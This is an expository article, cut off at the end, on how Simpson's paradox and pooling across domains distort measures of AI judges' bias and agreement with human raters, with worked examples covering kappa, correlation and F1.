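# Simpson's Paradox and Pooling Errors in the Assessment of AI Judges

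## AI judges, human raters and the figures that compare them

An AI judge is a language model prompted or trained to grade the output of other language models, either by scoring a single answer or by choosing the better of two. Developers use AI judges to rank systems, compare versions of a product and select training data. They check the judges against human labels, which are the ratings or preferences that people gave to the same answers. The check usually yields one number computed over many kinds of prompts, and statisticians have long known that such combined numbers can mislead. In Simpson's paradox, a comparison on the combined data gives one result, while the same comparison within every subgroup gives the opposite result. In milder pooling errors, the combined figure hides or exaggerates what happens in the subgroups without reversing it.

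### What the judge does, and why developers use one

To use a model as a judge, a developer writes a prompt that contains the question, the answer or answers to grade, the criteria and the reply format. The model generates text, and a program extracts the verdict from it. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) describes the common verdict formats, which are a score on a scale such as 1 to 5 or 1 to 10, a yes or no, and a choice between two answers, often with the option of a tie. Scoring many systems takes fewer judgments than comparing every pair, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of systems. Choices between two answers reveal small differences that separate scores can miss.

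The main attraction of AI judges is their low cost. Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) paid human raters an average of $25 an hour for *PRIMEAPE*, a benchmark that tests AI judges in seven languages. Raters took about 12 minutes per comparison to give a preference on five criteria and write a reason for each. That is $5 a comparison, or roughly $11,000 for the benchmark's 2,205 comparisons, excluding review. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 models as judges, with list prices between $0.15 and $5 per million tokens (word fragments) of input. At those prices, a thousand-token comparison costs at most half a cent, excluding the model's short reply.

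Ordinary software costs even less than AI judges, and developers generally use it when a program can check the answer, for example by running tests on code. Open-ended answers are harder to check this way. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, says that AI judges are flexible and scale well, but that their verdicts vary between runs and developers need to check them against human graders. The guide gives the example of Descript, a video-editing company that moved from manual grading to AI judges. Descript wrote the criteria itself and still has people check the results periodically.

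The use of AI judges spread quickly after 2023. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) compared GPT-4 with 58 human raters on MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with the humans 85% of the time, and the humans agreed with each other 81% of the time. With ties counted, the figures fall to 66% and 63%. GPT-4 is now long out of date, but people still quote a single agreement rate for AI judges.

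### Judge bias

Judge bias is the mean of the judge's verdict minus the human label, taken over the same items:

judge bias = (1/n) × Σ (judge verdict − human label)

If an AI judge gives three essays 7, 8 and 6 and a human rater gives them 6, 8 and 5, the differences are 1, 0 and 1, and the bias is their mean, +0.67. For choices between two answers, the analyst picks a feature and codes each verdict as 1 for the answer with that feature, 0 for the other answer and 0.5 for a tie. The bias is then the judge's win rate for answers with the feature minus the human rater's.

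A judge with zero bias matches these raters on average, but its verdicts may still be wrong, and it may disagree with the raters on any particular item. The raters may also disagree with each other. In *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026), two researchers gave the same label to 266 of 400 pairs of answers.

Three biases recur in the literature. Zheng and colleagues described all of them in 2023, and *Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2024) included them in a catalogue of twelve. The three biases matter for pooling because their size changes with the kind of prompt.

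A judge with position bias chooses an answer partly because of its position in the prompt. Researchers measure this by presenting each pair of answers in both orders. Mikhailov and colleagues scored a verdict +1 for the first slot, −1 for the second and 0 for a tie. Human preference depends on the answer rather than the slot, so it contributes +1 in one order and −1 in the other. These cancel, leaving the judge's bias. Across twelve judges, all from 2025 or earlier, the average bias was +0.14, ranging from −0.07 for GPT-5 to +0.48 for the small model Qwen2.5-7B. It was +0.20 for judgments of relevance and +0.06 for naturalness.

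Whether a judge favors the first or second summary can depend on where the article sits in the prompt. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) asked four judges to compare summaries of news articles. Swapping the order of the summaries changed the winner in 24% to 53% of pairs, depending on the judge and the layout. The summary placed next to the article won more often in seven of eight settings, whether it came first or second.

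People also tend to prefer longer answers, so a judge's length bias is the rate at which it picks the longer response minus the human rate. In PRIMEAPE, the judges picked the longer response in 64.9% of comparisons and the human raters in 60.2%, a judge bias of +4.7 points. On overall quality, the gap was close to zero when the two responses were of similar length and reached +9.1 points when one was at least twice as long as the other. By language, the gap was between +7.5 and +8.9 points in English, Norwegian, Spanish and Urdu, and was lowest in Hindi at −2.8, although the Hindi figure is about zero when the three weakest judges are excluded.

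Other estimates are hard to reconcile. Zarei and colleagues found that the longer summary won 74% of decided pairs, and 57% after they held every summary to a length budget. Before the budget, the correlation between extra length and winning was about 0.25. Norman and colleagues measured a similar correlation on MT-Bench and found it was below 0.011 for all 21 of their judges. The studies used different tasks and instructions, which may fully explain the gap. Neither team subtracted a human preference for length, so neither figure measures judge bias in the sense used here.

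**Own model family.** Some judges give extra credit to answers from models by the same developer. This bias is the easiest of the three to mismeasure, because a judge may rate its own family's answers highly when they are in fact better. Awuni and colleagues had four open-weight model families judge one another's answers, with every judge seeing every pairing. The Qwen judge supported Qwen answers 16 points more than it supported the rest, while the Yi judge showed no such preference for Yi answers. These results mix bias with answer quality, because Qwen was the strongest family and Yi the weakest. When the team held the answers fixed and changed the judge, Qwen answers received 62.0% support from the Qwen judge and 54.4% from the other three, and Yi answers received 49.7% from the Yi judge and 42.1% from the others. Both families therefore gained 7.6 points from their own judge. The average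 gain across all four families was 6.7 points, which is larger than eight of the nine gaps between neighbours in the top ten of AlpacaEval, a public ranking that relies on an AI judge.

Human labels offer another way to separate quality from favouritism, but a judge may simply be more lenient than people are towards every model. To account for this, Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, fit a regression that predicts the judge's score from the human score, with one term for the judge's general leniency and further terms for its own answers and those of its family. Only the further terms count as favouritism. In PRIMEAPE, which uses human labels and other judges as controls, nine of twelve pairings of a judge with a related model showed a preference of 5.2 to 11.0 points. The preference varied even among one developer's models. GPT-4o-mini favoured its own responses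 by 10 points and marked down those of GPT-4 by 7.

### Four figures for comparing a judge with people

Most validation studies report one or more of the following.

| Figure | How to compute it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | Share of items on which the judge and the human give the same verdict | Same choice on 80 of 100 pairs: 80% |
| Cohen's kappa | (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) | Both choose answer A on 70% of pairs, so chance gives 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58, and 80% agreement becomes 0.22 / 0.42 = 0.52 |
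| Pearson correlation | How closely the two sets of scores follow a straight line, from −1 to 1 | Human scores 2, 4, 6; judge scores 4, 6, 8: correlation 1.0 |
| Mean score difference | Judge's mean score minus the human mean on the same items, which is the judge bias | The same scores: +2 |

Raw agreement is the easiest of these figures to understand and to inflate. Human raters in PRIMEAPE called 94.6% of the safety comparisons a tie. A program that always answered "tie" would agree with them 94.6% of the time but have a kappa of zero. Less extreme cases are common. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare*, a 2026 scoping review, cites a study with raw agreement of 0.80 and a kappa of 0.59 on the same data.

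Norman and colleagues report a much wider gap. On MT-Bench, their 21 judges reached 79% to 85% raw agreement but a kappa of only 0.38 to 0.51. They attribute the difference to chance agreement, but correcting for chance would not lower the figures that far. If three labels (A, B and tie) are equally common, chance agreement is one third, and 83% raw agreement would give a kappa of about 0.75. With two equally common labels, it would give 0.66. The treatment of ties is a more likely explanation, since their agreement rate leaves out the items that humans called a tie and their kappa appears to include them. The 2023 result for GPT-4 is consistent with this. Its 66% agreement with ties counted comes to 0.49 after correction for a chance rate of one third, which is within the range for the 2026 judges. Two figures can therefore differ because they describe different items, even without any difference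 in domains.

Correlation misses a different kind of error, a constant offset. In the last two rows of the table, the judge scores every answer two points too high, yet its correlation with the human scores is perfect. *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark for legal reasoning in German law, therefore reports the size of the judge's errors alongside correlation. It also reports kappa for the pass mark, because a judge that ranks exam scripts well can still fail the wrong candidates. A constant offset does no harm if the aim is only to rank systems, but an offset that differs between domains or between systems can do harm.

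### Who sets the weights

Suppose a test set contains several domains, meaning kinds of prompt such as coding, mathematics or creative writing. The pooled judge bias is the sum of all the differences divided by the number of items. Grouping the sum by domain gives

pooled bias = w₁b₁ + w₂b₂ + … + wₖbₖ

where b is the judge bias within a domain and w is that domain's share of the items. These shares are the domain mix. The pooled figure is thus a weighted average of the domain figures, and it depends on the mix as much as on the judge. Take a judge that is too generous by 0.2 points on coding and by 1.0 on creative writing. On a test set with 80% coding the pooled bias is 0.36. On one with 80% creative writing it is 0.84. Nothing about the judge has changed.

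Raw agreement follows the same formula, but kappa and Pearson correlation do not. Kappa depends on the chance rate in the pooled data, and Pearson correlation depends on the spread of the pooled scores, so the pooled value of either can fall outside the range of the domain values.

Researchers choose the weights in a pooled score, and they seldom base them on what users do. Zheng and colleagues wrote ten questions for each of eight categories, so mathematics and roleplay each count for an eighth of MT-Bench. Of PRIMEAPE's 2,205 comparisons, 1,242 are in English and 86 in Spanish, but Mikhailov and colleagues average their position scores over languages, which gives the two equal weight. Had they weighted by the number of comparisons, the overall position score would have been roughly +0.17 instead of +0.14, because English is among the languages with the strongest position bias. Both averages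 are correct, but they measure different things, and a reader who sees only the overall score cannot tell how it was weighted.

### Which figure to believe

A gap between the pooled figure and the domain figures may be harmless. But opposite biases may also cancel out in the pooled figure, or the pooled comparison may reverse the result found in every domain. Either way, somebody has to act on one figure or the other, and a mistake has different consequences for a team choosing a judge for a general-purpose leaderboard than for one that wants to train a coding model on the same judge's scores. When the figures disagree, which should be believed, and for which decision?

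There are four competing proposals for handling differences in a judge's accuracy across domains. The first is to rely on the pooled figure, provided the domain mix resembles the intended use, because it uses the most data and many decisions need a single number. The second is to report every domain separately, because someone with a coding task is affected by the judge's errors on coding, not its average error. The third is to separate the data by a factor only if the analysts' causal account makes it a confounder, meaning that it influences both of the things they are comparing, because the data alone cannot show whether to pool. The fourth is to adjust the judge's outputs group by group until they are calibrated within each group as well as overall, so that about 70% of the cases given a 70% probability turn out as predicted.

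## How pooling domains can hide, inflate or reverse a judge's bias

More than a century before anyone used a language model as a judge, statisticians knew that pooled figures could mislead. In *Notes on the Theory of Association of Attributes in Statistics* (1903), Yule invented a trait that half of all fathers and sons have, but only 10% of mothers and daughters. The trait is not inherited, so a father who has it is no more likely than other fathers to have a son with it, and the same is true of mothers and daughters. Yule then mixed the two records in equal parts. In the mixture, 30% of all children have the trait, but the rate is 43% among children whose recorded parent has it. The trait appears to be inherited only because parents who have it are mostly men, and Yule paired each parent with a child of the same sex, so their children are mostly sons, who have the trait more often.

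The paradox is named after Edward Simpson, who published a short paper on it in 1951. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* (2021) reproduces his table of 52 patients. Among men, 8 of 13 treated patients and 4 of 7 untreated patients recovered. Among women, 12 of 27 treated patients and 2 of 5 untreated patients did. The recovery rate was about 4 percentage points higher with treatment in each sex, but overall, exactly half of each treatment group recovered. The association disappears in the pooled data, rather than reversing, because about two thirds of the treated patients were women, who recovered less often with or without treatment, while most of the untreated patients were men.

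The best-known real case is Bickel, Hammel and O'Connell's 1975 study of graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley. According to the University of Pennsylvania's teaching page *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions?*, Berkeley admitted about 44% of its 8,442 male applicants and 35% of its 4,321 female applicants. But each department made its own decisions, and the researchers found no general preference for men when they examined the departments separately. Women had applied more often than men to departments that rejected most of their applicants. A companion page from the University of Pennsylvania gives the figures for six departments.

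| Department | All applicants | Women's share of applicants | Men admitted | Women admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 933 | 12% | 62% | 82% |
| B | 585 | 4% | 63% | 68% |
| C | 918 | 65% | 37% | 34% |
| D | 792 | 47% | 33% | 35% |
| E | 584 | 67% | 28% | 24% |
| F | 714 | 48% | 6% | 7% |
| Total | 4,526 | 41% | 45% | 30% |

Scientific American's *How a statistical paradox can make research findings fall apart* notes that women did better in four of the six departments, while men did better in C and E. Berkeley is therefore not a complete reversal either. To compare men and women on the same mix of departments, the Pennsylvania page weights each department by its total number of applicants. The adjusted admission rates are 39% for men and 43% for women. Almost all of that four-point gap comes from department A, where only 108 women applied. Across the other five departments, the same weights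 give men and women nearly equal rates. An adjusted rate still pools the departments, so it can hide differences between them, just as the raw rate did.

Teaching examples of Simpson's paradox are often tidier than the real cases behind them. *Simpson's paradox in psychological science* (Kievit, Frankenhuis and colleagues, 2013) uses a simplified version of the Berkeley admissions case with two faculties, in which women are admitted at a higher rate than men in both (97% to 91%, and 33% to 20%) but at a lower rate overall (78% to 84%). Complete reversals do occur in real data, though. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* (2026) describes one from the demographer Nathan Keyfitz, who studied Canadian families between 1971 and 1976. French-speaking families had more children than English-speaking ones both in Quebec (1.80 to 1.64) and in the other provinces (2.14 to 1.97), but fewer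 in Canada as a whole (1.85 to 1.95). This happened because families of both languages were smaller in Quebec, where 85.3% of the French-speaking families lived, compared with 6.1% of the English-speaking ones.

### Opposite biases that cancel

The simplest pooling error for an AI judge is masking, in which biases in opposite directions cancel out. It involves no comparison between groups. Suppose a judge scores answers out of 100 and is 10 points too generous on each of 500 coding answers and 10 points too harsh on each of 500 chat answers. The differences add up to 5,000 − 5,000, so the pooled bias is 0. The judge passes a check for pooled bias even though it is wrong by 10 points on every answer.

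The average error, ignoring sign, would be 10 here, which would reveal the problem. In real data, this average also includes the ordinary disagreement between any two raters, so a high value alone does not show that the judge's bias differs between domains.

Pooling over slices other than domains can also mask a judge's bias. In PRIMEAPE, GPT-4o-mini's preference was +10 points for its own responses and −7 points for GPT-4's. The equal-weight average is +1.5, which describes neither result.

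A complete reversal, on the other hand, is impossible for this statistic. The pooled bias is the weighted sum of the domain biases b, and its weights, the domains' shares of the items, are never negative and add up to 1. Let m be the smallest of the domain biases and M the largest. Putting m in place of every b can only lower the sum, and the result is m, because the shares add up to 1. Putting M in place of every b can only raise it, and the result is M. Therefore

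m ≤ pooled bias ≤ M

If the judge is too generous in every domain, m is above zero, and so is the pooled bias. If the pooled bias is exactly zero, either the judge is unbiased in every domain that has any weight, or it is too generous in some and too harsh in others. Changing the domain mix can move the pooled bias between m and M but never outside them. The same argument applies to raw agreement, and to the judge's win rate for longer answers minus the human win rate, provided both win rates come from the same pairs.

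The proof requires the judge and the raters to have scored the same items, so that each domain has the same weight in both means. Developers can break this condition without noticing. Human labels are expensive, so a team might run the judge on 1,000 answers and pay people to rate only 100 of them. Suppose the 1,000 answers are 80% coding and 20% chat, but the team picks 50 of each for human rating so that chat has enough labels. People give coding answers 50 on average and chat answers 80, and the judge gives 55 and 85, which is 5 points too generous in both domains. But the judge's overall mean is 0.8 × 55 + 0.2 × 85 = 61, and the human mean is 65, so the judge looks 4 points too harsh. The team can avoid this error by using only the 100 answers that have both scores and averaging the difference between the two scores on each answer.

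### Groups with different domain mixes

Analysts often want to know whether a judge treats one kind of answer better than another, for example long answers better than short ones. They might subtract the human score from the judge's score for each answer, then compare the average difference for the two kinds. Each kind's pooled average is a weighted average of its domain averages, so it lies between the lowest and highest of them. But the weights depend on how many answers come from each domain, and they can differ between the two kinds, so the pooled comparison can reverse the result found in every domain. In the invented data below, the number of answers is in brackets.

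| Domain | Long answers | Short answers | Long minus short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | −10 (90) | −20 (10) | +10 |
| Chat | +20 (10) | +10 (90) | +10 |
| Pooled | −7 (100) | +7 (100) | −14 |

The judge's pooled bias is (90 × −10 + 10 × 20) / 100 = −7 for long answers and (10 × −20 + 90 × 10) / 100 = +7 for short answers. Length helps by 10 points in each domain but appears to hurt by 14 points overall, because the judge is harsh on coding and most long answers are coding answers. The same data also show masking, since the judge's bias is −11 across all coding answers and +11 across all chat answers, but 0 overall.

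It is possible to see exactly where the 14 points come from. For answers of either length, the judge is 30 points more generous in chat than in coding. Chat makes up 10% of the long answers and 90% of the short ones. The pooled gap is then

10 + 30 × (0.1 − 0.9) = 10 − 24 = −14

The first term is the effect of length within a domain, and the second is the effect of the domain mix. The second outweighs the first once the two chat shares differ by more than a third. If chat made up one third of the long answers and two thirds of the short ones, the pooled gap would be zero, and pooling would hide the length bias as it hid the benefit for Simpson's patients. If chat's share of the long answers were lower by less than a third, the pooled gap would have the right sign but be too small. If chat's share were higher among the long answers than the short ones, the pooled gap would be too large. It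 would be 34 points if chat made up 90% of the long answers and 10% of the short ones.

If the lowest domain figure for long answers is above the highest for short answers, no mix of domains can reverse the comparison. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives this test for success rates, and it also holds for averages. In the table, the long figures run from −10 to +20 and the short ones from −20 to +10. These ranges overlap, so some mix will produce a reversal, and an analyst who has only the pooled figures cannot rule it out.

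Yule illustrated the remedy with a trial of an antitoxin on patients of both sexes, where he advised giving it to the same proportion of each. When the groups being compared have the same mix, the second term of the formula is zero. An analyst can get the same effect in existing data by reweighting, as in the Berkeley calculation. If coding and chat each count for half, long answers average +5 and short answers −5, and the gap is the correct 10 points.

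Many tests of judges are designed so that long and short answers come from the same mix of domains. When a judge chooses between a longer and a shorter answer to the same prompt, each prompt contributes one of each, so domain cannot be associated with length. These tests can still understate or average away a length bias that varies by domain, but they cannot reverse one that has the same sign in every domain. The risk is greater when researchers collect single scores from many prompts and relate them to answer length. Even with equal mixes of domains, some other factor, such as prompt difficulty, may differ between long and short answers within a domain. Whether to separate the data by such a factor depends on what causes what, which researchers cannot determine from the data alone.

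The Stanford Encyclopedia cites simulations by Pavlides and Perlman that put the probability of a complete reversal at no more than 3% for randomly generated tables with two groups, two outcomes and two subpopulations. This figure is a weak guide for AI judges because evaluation data are not random. Answer length, the systems that wrote the answers and the judge's leniency can all vary with the domain. Researchers can also split the same data in dozens of ways, and each split is another chance for a reversal.

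**Odds ratios** can change after pooling even when long and short answers have the same mix of domains. Analysts often model a judge's choices with logistic regression, which expresses effects as odds ratios. Suppose that a judge accepts 90% of long and 50% of short answers in chat, and 50% of long and 10% of short answers in coding. The odds of acceptance are nine times higher for long answers in both domains. With equal numbers in all four cells, the pooled rates are 70% and 30%, and the odds ratio is (70/30) / (30/70) = 5.4. The gap in acceptance rates is 40 percentage points in each domain and in the pooled data. With equal mixes, the pooled odds ratio cannot reverse a direction the domains share, but it can fall outside the range of the domain values, which a weighted average never does. A team that reports odds ratios may find a smaller length effect after pooling even though it balanced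 its domains.

### Agreement that comes from the domains

Cohen's kappa can err in the other direction, because its chance rate depends on how often each rater accepts answers overall. Suppose the judge and the human raters each accept 90% of chat answers and 10% of coding answers, and their choices are independent within each domain. In either domain they agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of answers, which is the rate expected by chance, so kappa is 0.

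When equal numbers of answers from the two domains are pooled, raw agreement is still 82%. But the judge and the raters each accept 50% of the pooled answers, so the agreement expected by chance falls to 50%, and kappa becomes (0.82 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.64. A judge that cannot tell good answers from bad ones within either domain would therefore score higher than all 21 real judges that Norman and colleagues tested on MT-Bench. Its kappa is high because it accepts most chat answers and rejects most coding answers, as the human raters do.

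Yule's illusory inheritance is the same phenomenon, and kappa for his mixed record of parents and children would be 0.19. He also derived the general formula. If the two raters are independent within each of two domains, then the share of items that both accept exceeds the chance level in the pooled data by

w(1 − w)(p₁ − p₂)(q₁ − q₂)

where w is the first domain's share of the items, p₁ and p₂ are the judge's acceptance rates in the two domains, and q₁ and q₂ are the raters' rates. In the example this is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.16. The items that both reject exceed chance by the same amount, which makes up the 32 points between 82% and 50%.

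According to the formula, the inflation shrinks quickly as the domains become more alike. With acceptance rates of 70% and 30%, pooled kappa would be only 0.16. The inflation disappears if either the judge or the raters accept answers at the same rate in both domains. It becomes negative if the judge is lenient where the raters are strict, so pooling can make a judge look either better or worse than it is within the domains.

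Most real judges have some skill, but pooling can raise kappa for them too. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* (2026) describes a data set in which two examiners agreed on 53 of 60 eyes, or 88%. Both said yes for 52 eyes and no for one, and kappa was 0.18. The article then changes the split of agreements to 27 and 26, which leaves the agreement rate at 88% but raises kappa to 0.77. Pooling can balance the agreements in the same way. If a second set of 60 eyes had the reverse counts, with 52 shared noes and one shared yes, kappa would be 0.18 in each set and 0.77 in the two combined.

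*Artificial intelligence algorithm for predicting cardio-cerebrovascular risk in type 2 diabetes* (2025) compared an algorithm's risk ratings with conventional diagnostic tools in two groups of patients, one at very high risk and one at low risk. For heart disease, there was no agreement beyond chance in either group. The researchers thought that empty cells in their tables had distorted these results, so they combined the groups, and kappa rose from 0 to 0.09, which they rightly still called low. Their concern about the separate figures was reasonable, because kappa is unreliable when nearly all the verdicts in a group are the same. But combining a high-risk group with a low-risk one can also raise kappa, because a difference between the groups then counts as agreement about patients. The rise alone doesn't show whether combining the groups corrected a distortion or introduced this error.

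Statisticians who study agreement between doctors are more cautious. They calculate the coefficient separately for each stratum, such as a hospital or a level of severity, and test whether the values could be equal. *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* describes several such tests for kappa and adds one for AC1, another coefficient that corrects for chance. If the values are compatible, the analyst can combine them into a common estimate. For the judge that draws lots, any weighted average of the two domain kappas is correctly 0.

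Even so, the pooled 0.64 has some meaning. When the judge filters a mixed stream of chat and coding answers, its verdicts match the human ones 82% of the time, far more often than a coin toss would. A rule that accepts all chat and rejects all coding would do better still, matching people on 90%. The judge is no help, however, in choosing the best of several coding answers.

### Correlation within and between domains

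The same mechanism affects scores on a scale. Tu, Gunnell and Gilthorpe (2008), in *Simpson's Paradox, Lord's Paradox, and Suppression Effects are the same phenomenon*, use hypothetical medical scenarios to show that controlling for a third variable can reverse, weaken or strengthen an association, whether the variables are categories, measurements or a combination of the two. For correlation there is an exact formula. Huang (2026), in *A Unified Theory of Scale*, proves it for data that statistical agencies release by map zone, and notes that an equivalent form appeared in 1950. The algebra is the same if the zones are domains:

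r = √(st) × r_between + √((1 − s)(1 − t)) × r_within

Here r is the pooled correlation between human and judge scores, s is the share of the variance in human scores that lies between domains, and t is the same share for judge scores. The between-domain correlation, r_between, is the correlation between each domain's average human score and its average judge score, weighted by domain size. The within-domain correlation, r_within, is the correlation between human and judge scores after subtracting each domain's human average from its human scores and its judge average from its judge scores.

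To derive the formula, we split each score's difference from the overall mean into two parts: the score's difference from its domain's average, and that average's difference from the overall mean. Multiplying the sum of these parts for the human score by the same sum for the judge's score gives four products. When we average over all items, two of the products drop out, because the differences from a domain's average add up to zero within the domain. The other two become the covariance within domains and the covariance between them. Dividing their total by the two standard deviations gives the formula.

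The pooled correlation therefore has the opposite sign to the within-domain correlation exactly when r_between and r_within have opposite signs and √(st) × |r_between| is larger than √((1 − s)(1 − t)) × |r_within|. Huang illustrates this with three zones. The correlation is +0.63 within zones and −1.00 between them, and about 75% of the variance of each variable lies between zones. The pooled correlation is −0.60. With the same two correlations, the sign would still reverse if any share above 39% of the variance of each variable lay between zones.

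Unlike the mean difference, correlation can reverse even when the judge and the raters score the same items. For example, people might score three coding answers 7, 8 and 9 while a judge scores them 3, 4 and 5, and score three chat answers 3, 4 and 5 while the judge scores them 7, 8 and 9. The judge ranks the answers perfectly within each domain, with a correlation of 1.0, but the correlation over all six answers is −0.71. The judge's bias is −4 in coding and +4 in chat, so it is 0 in the pooled data. Someone who looked only at the pooled figures would wrongly conclude that this judge is unbiased and cannot tell good answers from bad.

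For AI judges, inflation is probably the more common problem. A negative correlation between domain averages requires a judge to give higher scores in the domains where people give lower ones. Judges and people seem more likely to roughly agree on which domains have the better answers. If half of the variance in both sets of scores lies between domains, the domain averages correlate perfectly and the within-domain correlation is 0.2, then the pooled correlation is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6. The effect is modest when the domains have similar averages. In another of Huang's examples, a between-zone correlation of +0.99 raised the pooled figure only from +0.14 to +0.21, because only 13% of the variance of one variable and 6% of the other lay between zones. Reporting these two shares alongside the correlation would let readers judge how much the domains had contributed.

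Regression slopes follow a similar rule. The pooled slope is a weighted average of the slope through the domain averages and the slope within domains, and the weight on the first is the share of the predictor's variance that lies between domains. If a researcher regresses the judge's excess on answer length, and length varies mainly between domains, the pooled slope will mostly reflect differences between domains, even if the slope within domains is different.

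The between-domain part also depends on where the analyst draws the boundaries. In a simulation, Huang grouped the same 400 small areas into 20 connected zones in different ways, and the correlation between zone averages ranged from −0.95 to +1.00, compared with +0.35 in the underlying data. The extreme values came from a search that used the data to choose the zones, so they show what is possible rather than what is typical. Huang also proves that some grouping will produce any chosen correlation if there are three or more groups, the population is continuous and the two variables are not exactly linearly related. The overall mean is the same for every grouping. Test sets are finite and their domains usually have natural boundaries, but an analyst who defines the domains after seeing the scores has more freedom than the result suggests. The same caution applies to correlations between averages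 for whole systems, which are also between-group correlations.

### Averages of F1 and other ratios

When developers use a judge to detect something rare, such as unsafe answers, they often report F1 instead of accuracy. F1 combines precision, the share of the judge's flags that are correct, with recall, the share of the truly bad answers that it flags. If human labels define which answers are bad, then

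F1 = 2 × correct flags / (judge's flags + human flags)

The pooled F1 is a weighted average of the domain F1 scores, where each domain's weight is the judge's number of flags plus the raters' number of flags. A judge that flags more answers in a domain gives that domain more weight in its own score. Two judges can therefore have different weights on identical items, so one can score higher in every domain and still have a lower pooled F1. Suppose the raters flag 100 bad answers in coding and 100 in chat.

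| Domain | Judge A: flags (correct) | Judge A: F1 | Judge B: flags (correct) | Judge B: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 100 (90) | 0.90 | 100 (88) | 0.88 |
| Chat | 300 (60) | 0.30 | 20 (17) | 0.28 |
| Pooled | 400 (150) | 0.50 | 120 (105) | 0.66 |

Judge A has a slightly higher F1 than judge B in each domain but a much lower pooled F1. A flagged 300 chat answers, most of them false alarms, so chat gets two thirds of the weight in its pooled F1, compared with three eighths in B's. The plain average of the two domain F1 scores is 0.60 for A and 0.58 for B. Pooling can reverse precision in the same way, because each domain is weighted by the number of answers the judge flagged. Recall weights each domain by the number of answers people flagged, which is the same for both judges, so pooling can't reverse it.

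*Simpson's Bias in NLP Training* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) studies the most extreme form of this gap, in which every item is its own group. It defines Simpson's bias as the difference between a metric on a whole data set and the average of the same metric over single items. For a ratio of sums, the two values are equal if every item has the same denominator or the same ratio. Accuracy has no Simpson's bias because every item has a denominator of one.

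F1 does much worse. For a single item with a yes-or-no label, F1 may be zero divided by zero, so programmers add a small constant to the top and bottom of the ratio. The item's F1 is then 1 if the verdict is right and close to 0 if it is wrong, so averaging over items gives approximately the share of correct verdicts, which is accuracy. Yuan and colleagues prove that for every permissible constant, the average depends only on the error rate. This defeats the purpose of F1. If 5% of answers are unsafe, a judge that never flags anything has an accuracy of 95% but an F1 of 0.

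Their experiments checked whether the whole-set metric and the averaged metric moved in the same direction at successive steps of training. On two paraphrase-recognition datasets, the directions differed at 59 of 115 steps and 46 of 100. For machine translation, scored with BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation, they differed at 77 of 195. These counts probably overstate the practical danger. A model changes little from one step to the next, so small fluctuations can move the two metrics in opposite directions even if both would rank two clearly different models the same way.

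The team also compared models trained on an averaged, F1-like objective with models trained on cross-entropy, the standard objective. The F1-like objective gave slightly lower F1 on the paraphrase tasks (89.00 against 89.78, and 87.39 against 87.84) and clearly lower F1 on recognising names in German text (82.61 against 86.14). These results fit the theory, which predicts that optimising an average that amounts to accuracy won't improve F1. The evidence is indirect, because the two objectives differ in other ways and the team could not train on the whole-set F1 itself.

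## The case for one pooled figure

A team that must choose one system for all its users has good reason to rely on the pooled figure if the test prompts have the same domain mix as the prompts the system will receive. Suppose 60% of a chatbot's prompts ask for writing, 30% for code and 10% for mathematics, and a system answers 80%, 60% and 50% of these acceptably. A user's chance of getting an acceptable answer is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 71%. The average over a random sample of the chatbot's prompts estimates this number directly, so the team doesn't have to define the domains.

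The pooled figure also uses every human label. With 400 labels and a true rate near 50%, the 95% margin of error is about 5 percentage points. If the team splits the same labels equally among eight domains, the margin in each is about 14 points.

One figure, chosen in advance, also prevents a developer from advertising whichever domain happened to go well. If a new system is no better than the old one in any of eight domains, there is still an 18% chance that at least one domain will show a statistically significant improvement at the usual 5% level. With 50 domains the chance is 72%. (Both figures treat the domains as independent.)

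Finally, deciding which system is better overall requires weighing the domains against each other. If the new system is 6 points better on coding and 3 points worse on writing, it is better overall whenever coding makes up more than a third of the prompts. If a report gives only the two separate results, readers have to do this calculation themselves.

### Correcting a pooled score for the judge's errors

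If an AI judge supplies the ratings, the pooled score includes its errors. For yes-or-no verdicts, two numbers describe them. Sensitivity, q₁, is the probability that the judge accepts an answer that people accept. Specificity, q₀, is the probability that it rejects an answer that people reject. If people would accept a share θ of the answers, the judge will on average accept

observed rate = q₁θ + (1 − q₀)(1 − θ)

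Solving for θ gives the corrected rate:

corrected rate = (observed rate + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 for medical screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to AI judges, estimating q₀ and q₁ from a small set of answers rated by both people and the judge. In the paper's main example, sensitivity is 0.9 and specificity is 0.7. If half the answers are good, this judge accepts 60% of them, and the formula recovers the true rate, (0.60 + 0.70 − 1) / 0.60 = 0.50. Without the correction, the judge's acceptance rate is too high when the true rate is below 75% and too low when it is above 75%.

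Lee and colleagues simulated this judge 10,000 times at each of 21 true rates, with 1,000 test answers and 200 human labels. The usual 95% interval around the raw score almost never contained the true rate, except at the few values where the two kinds of error roughly cancel. The interval around the corrected rate contained the true rate about 95% of the time at all 21 values.

They also used real votes from LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena), a website where people choose the better of two answers from anonymous models. With GPT-4.1-mini as the judge and a tenth of the votes as human labels, the correction brought the average bias close to zero for all six models tested. The intervals were valid, but at 18 to 27 points they were too wide to distinguish systems of similar quality.

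The effect on rankings was mixed. The table shows how often the estimated order of the six models exactly matched the human order across 100 random splits of the votes.

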